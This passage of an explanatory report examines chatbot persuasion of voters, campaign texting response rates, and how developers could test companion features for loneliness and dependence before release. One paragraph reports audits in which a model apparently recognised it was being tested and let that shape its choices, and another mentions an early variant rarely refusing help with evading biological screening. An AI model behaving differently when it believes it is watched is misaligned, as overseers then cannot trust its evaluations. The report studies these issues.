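Elections depend on what people do, which their attitudes don't reliably predict. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, so chatbots can change people's actions as well as their survey answers.

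The versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, instructing the chatbot to provide information about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest extra signatures. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Across all the versions, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. The experiments compared only 15 and 8 versions, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a campaign that trains its chatbot to change opinions can't assume that the training will also help it win votes.

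A petition is also easier than a vote, because people can sign it at the end of the conversation. Participants in the study with the debaters and canvassers could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

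### From one conversation to an electorate

The effect on a whole electorate is roughly

change = effect in conversation × share that lasts × share of voters reached.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves its users' opinions by 10 points, 40% of the effect lasts until election day, and 5% of voters use it. The average opinion in the electorate moves by 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points. In Lin and colleagues' figures, about 1% of people changed their stated vote for each point on the scale. At that rate, two voters in 1,000 would change sides, and the gap between the candidates would move by 0.4 percentage points, which would change the result only of a very close election.

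| Scenario | Effect in conversation | Share that lasts | Voters reached | Change across the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 40% | 5% | 0.20 |
| Conversation ten months before the vote | 10 | 14% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Fewer voters reply | 10 | 40% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Persuasion training adds a third | 13.3 | 40% | 5% | 0.27 |
| Half of all voters reached | 10 | 40% | 50% | 2.00 |

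A chatbot's effect on an election depends far more on how many people it reaches than on how persuasive it is. Survey experiments can't measure reach because they pay everyone to take part.

### Who talks to a campaign's chatbot

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people outside a survey by running advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

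Campaigns get similar response rates by text message. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that 1.1 million people got the texts and just over 10,000 replied, again 0.9%. A company quoted in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%.

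Taylor won easily, but the reports mention no control group, so we can't tell from her victory whether the chatbot helped. If each of the 10,000 conversations had a lasting effect of 4 points, the chatbot would have gained her about 400 votes. That effect would have been hard to detect even in an experiment. If the group had texted only a random half of the 1.1 million, and could somehow have seen how everyone voted, the margin of error would still have been about 0.2 percentage points, five times the expected effect.

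Four points may also be too high an estimate for text messages. In the comparison with debaters, the AI models wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to about 55 words and made them wait a minute and a half before each reply, their effect fell by 4.2 points and they did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Campaign chatbots answer quickly, but people probably won't read 300-word text messages.

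Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. A persuaded voter here means one more person who supports a policy a month later, not one more vote for a candidate. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that advertisements would keep 1% of their survey-experiment effect in the real world, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest estimate for advertisements from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%.

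With the median answer, the cost for advertisements falls from $100 to about $7, far below the chatbot's cost even if the chatbot loses none of its effect outside the survey. Newer models wouldn't close that gap. In the 2026 study by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect and conclude that advertising is currently much easier to scale.

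### How opponents and voters respond

Each participant in these experiments heard from one side, but in an election both sides can use chatbots. If one campaign reaches 5% of voters and its opponent reaches 4% with an equally persuasive chatbot, the net change is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 points. This offset is an equilibrium effect, because an opponent has little reason to react until the first campaign's chatbot reaches many people. The two efforts won't cancel out if only one side can afford the best models, or if the company that makes them decides which positions they will argue for.

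An opponent could also warn voters instead of trying to win them back. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two American experiments with about 3,200 people, in which a warning before the conversation reduced the chatbot's effect by about 46%. In the worked example, warning everyone would reduce the change from 0.20 to 0.11 points.

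*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which disclosing that a chatbot intended to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a label that only identified it as AI had little effect. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was just as persuasive when it admitted to being an AI as when it claimed to be human. According to NPR, California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people that they are texting with a virtual assistant, but these experiments suggest that such a notice will do little to make the assistant less persuasive.

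Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. The results may therefore already include some of the resistance that a warning produces, and voters who don't know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them could be easier to persuade.

### Paid attention and everyday use

There are good reasons to think the survey experiments overstate what a campaign could achieve. Participants had agreed to take part, expected payment, and gave the chatbot their attention for longer than most people give any political message. Hackenburg and colleagues call the difficulty of getting such attention elsewhere perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. However, their participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, and they continued for seven on average. People who sign up for paid surveys may still be more patient than other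 voters, and Chen and colleagues noticed that conversations with people recruited through Meta went differently from those with paid participants.

Chatbots that people already use could reach many more voters. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that tilted its chatbot's answers would not need to persuade anyone to start a conversation. The table's last row assumes that half of all voters are reached, which is implausible for a text-message campaign but not for a popular assistant. The row's 10-point effect may be too high for such an assistant, since one that openly argued for a candidate would attract attention and a subtle one would probably persuade less.

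Personalization could also have a larger effect in everyday use than in the experiments. It added only about 0.4 points in the British study, but the models there were given little more than a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and some basic facts such as age and party. An assistant with a year of someone's conversations in its memory would have much more information about them.

Repetition could matter even more. Suppose someone has ten monthly conversations on the same issue, the last of them a month before an election. Each has an immediate effect of 10 points, which fades to 4 after a month and 1.4 after ten months. If the effects add up, the total on election day is at least 14 points. If the conversations repeat the same arguments and each only restores what had faded, the total is 4 points, the same as from a single conversation a month before the election. Repeated use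 can even weaken an effect, as it did with the warm chatbots in the previous section.

The experiments described here can't settle this because they measured the effect of only one conversation on each issue. *Talk2AI* (2026) has begun to collect suitable data from 770 Italian adults, who each discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same chatbot once a week for four weeks.

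## What user studies can show before an AI system is released

Most chatbot studies described so far used models or products that were already available. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs an answer earlier, and often has only a few weeks to get one.

Suppose a company wants to add a companion to its chatbot. It randomly assigns 1,000 adults to use the companion and another 1,000 to use the ordinary chatbot, and after four weeks the two groups are equally lonely. The company might claim that this version did not make these people much lonelier in four weeks, that the released companion won't make its users lonelier over the following months, or that the company can keep training the companion to be more engaging without making anyone lonelier.

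### Three claims and the evidence they need

The trial can support the claim about these people over these four weeks if few of them dropped out and the company reports the margin of error. With 1,000 people per group, that margin is about 0.09 standard deviations. A finding of "no significant effect" then rules out an increase in loneliness larger than about 0.09, but not a smaller one.

A claim about the released companion also needs measurements over months, participants who resemble the eventual users, and some evidence about effects on people who don't use it. The company must also have tested the version it releases, which is hard because developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside safety test that began on October 26, 22 days before OpenAI released the model. The testers found that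 an early variant, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused to help evade biological screening. OpenAI then sent an updated variant that refused every time, and sent launch candidates on November 6. A four-week user study of those candidates would have ended in December, after the release.

The company has to test several versions trained to different strengths on the same objective before it can claim that further optimization will stay safe. A gain from light training can turn into a loss with heavier training, as in the earlier model of flattery. If one version raises users' wellbeing by 0.8 points, a version trained four times as hard might raise it by 3.2 points or lower it. Even then, the results would apply only to the range of training strengths tested and to that method of training.

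### What developers test now

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its safety tests. In recent cards, the tests of mental health and dependence mostly examine the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests using long conversations between the model and simulated users, covering mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The score was the share of the model's messages that complied with company policy. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) adds a set of test conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes both kinds of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists user wellbeing among the standard evaluations before release.

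Tests without real users are fast and can show that a model encourages dependence in a difficult conversation, but not whether anyone becomes dependent. A model may also recognize that it is in a test, a problem that tests on real users largely avoid. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this influence a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour.

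OpenAI has also used live A/B tests. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares two models with their predecessors on difficult fixed conversations and in real use.

| Model and topic | Fixed conversations, old → new | Live A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 0.944 → 0.883 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 0.466 → 0.684 | Slightly better, low confidence |
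| Instant, emotional reliance | 0.986 → 0.945 | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 0.812 → 0.785 | Better, high confidence |

The two methods show different directions of change in two of the four rows. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the fixed conversations approximate the worst cases and the A/B tests measure how often bad answers occur in ordinary use. But a company that had only the fixed conversations could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about ordinary use. OpenAI released both models and said it would keep measuring. It didn't publish how many users were in the A/B tests or how long the tests lasted, and its counts of undesired answers don't measure what happened to users.

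OpenAI attributes the wide margins of error to the rarity of bad answers and the small size of the tests. Rare outcomes among users, such as the signs of psychosis discussed earlier, are hard to detect for the same reason. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and that a similar share show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, each group in the invented companion trial would include one or two such people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.15% to 0.18%, a company would need about 290,000 people per group. The two groups together would have been less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI could run such a test if it judged the risk acceptable.

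Developers also study users for longer, but the clearest example is of a product already in use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) combined a randomized trial with records from ChatGPT, including three months of usage by about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. Records like these show how use changes over time but, without a comparison group, not whether the voice mode changed the users.

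### What safety frameworks and laws require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the dangerous capabilities that call for special safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses its models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Loneliness and dependence are not covered by these areas or by the seven points at the head of the card, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI handles emotional reliance separately, in the standard tests described above. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, but that category concerns large changes in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so it is closer to the subject of the persuasion experiments than to loneliness.

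Laws also mostly address slow harms indirectly. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, which leaves out harm spread over millions of conversations. SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots from the same year, requires companies, as enacted, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to give users they know are minors a reminder at least every three hours to take a break.

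The European Union goes somewhat further. Its AI Act bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, including, according to its preamble, harm that accumulates over time. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to mental wellbeing every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. None of these four laws requires a user trial, randomized or otherwise.

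### The dispute over trials on individuals

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that trials that assign individuals to conditions can't establish what a technology does to a society. One reason is interference between participants. Another is that removing something may not reverse its effect, as the results from X suggest. An effect can also change direction over time. A two-week trial of giving up smoking would show that quitting makes people irritable and heavier, but would miss the health benefits.

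Some effects are also too small for a trial to detect but large enough to matter to a country. The 2020 Facebook deactivation study, for example, estimated a 2.6% shift in votes, which was not statistically significant but could decide a close election.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li and colleagues argue that safety assessments focus too much on catastrophes and individual bad answers, a problem they call "trajectory neglect". Their example is a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the chatbot may make other explanations harder to consider. They cite no actual case of this. No single message would reveal the harm, and an average over all users could hide a few who became much worse.

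Defenders of randomized tests can reply that the alternatives produce worse errors. For example, some non-experimental estimates of the effect of Pandora's ads had the wrong sign. Simulating a whole society requires assumptions about how people affect one another, and experiments are usually the best way to check those assumptions.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues would keep the trials and combine them with other methods. Their example is Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts. People share a post much less once it has a note. But a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 US election, predicted that the notes would hardly reduce exposure to misinformation, because influential accounts spread much of it before any note appears. Observational studies later found that the notes did come too late to reduce engagement much, so the effect on sharing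 alone would have made the program look far more useful than it was.

Agreement between observational studies that rely on different assumptions is reassuring if the studies' errors are unrelated. In research on companion chatbots, the errors will often be related, because loneliness leads people to use the chatbots, and that pushes most observational results in the same direction.

The objection matters more for some harms than for others. If a user loses sleep or grows attached to a chatbot, most of the effect falls on that user, and a long enough individual trial can measure it. Such a trial is much less informative about whether teenagers will stop settling quarrels with one another once all their friends have an AI companion too.

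### Better designs and what they cost

Testing a version trained harder on the objective is the most direct way to study further optimization, but it exposes people to a version the company suspects may be worse. That seems defensible only with adults who know about the risk, and only after the company has used simulated conversations to screen out versions with obvious faults.

A staged release gives a product to a few people before everyone else. OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models as a limited preview and kept testing them before releasing them more widely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the next generation went to a limited set of organizations, and then to paying users over the following days. A stage of a few days could catch the sort of flattery that users noticed in GPT-4o, if someone had already set a threshold for stopping the release, but it would miss loneliness that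 takes months to develop. Three stages of three months each would be long enough to detect some slow harms, but they would delay the full release by nine months while competitors launched their own products.

A long holdout delays the launch less, because most users get the feature while a random 1% go without it for a year. If the companion relieves loneliness, the company is withholding help from the holdout group, although nobody knows that at the start. Consent is the harder problem. Companies usually rely on their terms of service for A/B tests, which seems inadequate when the possible harm is to people's mental health. But if they ask for permission, the people who agree may not be typical users. Launching in some regions before others would also capture effects between friends, but assigning whole groups instead of individuals makes the results less precise.

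Measuring people repeatedly reveals changes that a single survey would miss. In *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) list several, including novelty wearing off, users becoming more skilled, and users finding new purposes for a tool. They also warn that participants drop out, software updates change the system being studied, and detailed logs intrude on privacy.

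Outside researchers can check a company's claims only if they have data. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published a mental health evaluation in August 2026 based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 variants of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymized information about how real users seek mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly in cases such as role-play about suicide. To check a claim about long-term effects, researchers would also need to know which users got which version and how those users were doing months later. Li and colleagues warn that such monitoring can create privacy risks, and recommend obtaining consent and limiting data retention.

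They also respond to the objection that long studies are expensive and delay useful products. They propose matching the evidence required to what the developer says the product is for. A tool for one narrow task needs much less evidence than a companion that people are meant to confide in for years.

### A protocol for a companion feature

Suppose the companion remembers personal conversations, sometimes writes first, and was trained to bring users back the next day. The company could test it before release as follows. (The plan is invented, but the sample sizes come from standard formulas.)

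| Part of the trial | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | 9,000 consenting adults, half of them lonelier than average |
| Groups of 3,000 | Ordinary chatbot; companion planned for release; companion trained harder for return visits |
| Duration | 26 weeks, with participants free to use the chatbot as much as they like |
| Main outcome | Loneliness, measured at random times of day |
| Other outcomes | Sleep, time with other people, difficulty stopping |
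| Surveys | At the start and in weeks 4, 8, 13, 20 and 26 |

The random timing matters because a survey straight after a chat would mostly record temporary relief. The company decides in advance that an increase in loneliness of δ = 0.1 standard deviations would be unacceptable. To have a 90% chance of ruling that out if the companion has no effect, it needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / δ² ≈ 2,100

people per group at the end. Starting with 3,000 allows for 30% dropping out. The companion passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for added loneliness lies below 0.1 at week 26.

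An independent board, with no members from the product team, reviews the results in weeks 4, 8 and 13. It halts a companion group if that group is lonelier than the ordinary group by more than 2.58 standard errors, or about 0.07 standard deviations. If a companion is harmless, the chance that this rule halts its group at any of the three reviews is at most 1.5%. The board also pauses a group immediately if clinicians believe the companion contributed to a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency.

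This rule protects participants against large early harm. If the difference in loneliness rose steadily to 0.1 by week 26, it would be only 0.015 in week 4 and 0.05 in week 13, so the board would probably let the trial continue. The final survey is needed to detect such slow harm, and a company that stopped in week 8 because everything looked fine would have learned little about it.

If the planned version passes and the harder-trained one fails, the company can release the planned version but has no basis for training it further toward return visits. If both pass, the company can train the system as hard as it trained the second version. When the study ends, participants should be able to keep their companion or give it up gradually, since people in the earlier four-week trial were sad to lose theirs.

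A trial of 9,000 people is still too small to detect rare harms, so the release should start as an experiment. For three months, 300,000 consenting adults get the companion and another 300,000 don't. The company halts the rollout if signs of severe attachment or suicidal planning are significantly more common in the first group. Otherwise, it expands the release but keeps a random 1% without the companion for a year, and continues to survey samples of both groups.

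Paying participants $10 for each of the six surveys in the trial would cost at most $540,000, which is little for a major developer. The delay is a bigger problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, so the underlying model might change twice during a 26-week trial. The company could update the model for all three groups at the same time. The trial would then test a companion that changes as real products do, but nobody could tell which update caused a particular effect.

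### What no study before release can reveal

Even a perfect trial misses some rare harms. If none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, so a harm at that 1 in 1,000 rate would affect more than a million of them.

No trial can last longer than the time available before release. A surrogate index might extend the forecast, but it would need data on people who had used similar companions for years, which don't exist for a new kind of product. Users will also find uses the developer didn't think to test, and the company may retrain the companion on conversations it collects after launch.

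Most of the participants' friends don't have the companion, so the trial can't show what happens when they do. Once the companion is widely used, people may expect less of one another, or competitors may respond with companions that are harder to leave. The company has to keep measuring after release to detect these changes, and it needs to set aside comparison groups beforehand. Once everyone has had the companion for a year, the company can no longer form a group of similar people who have never had it.
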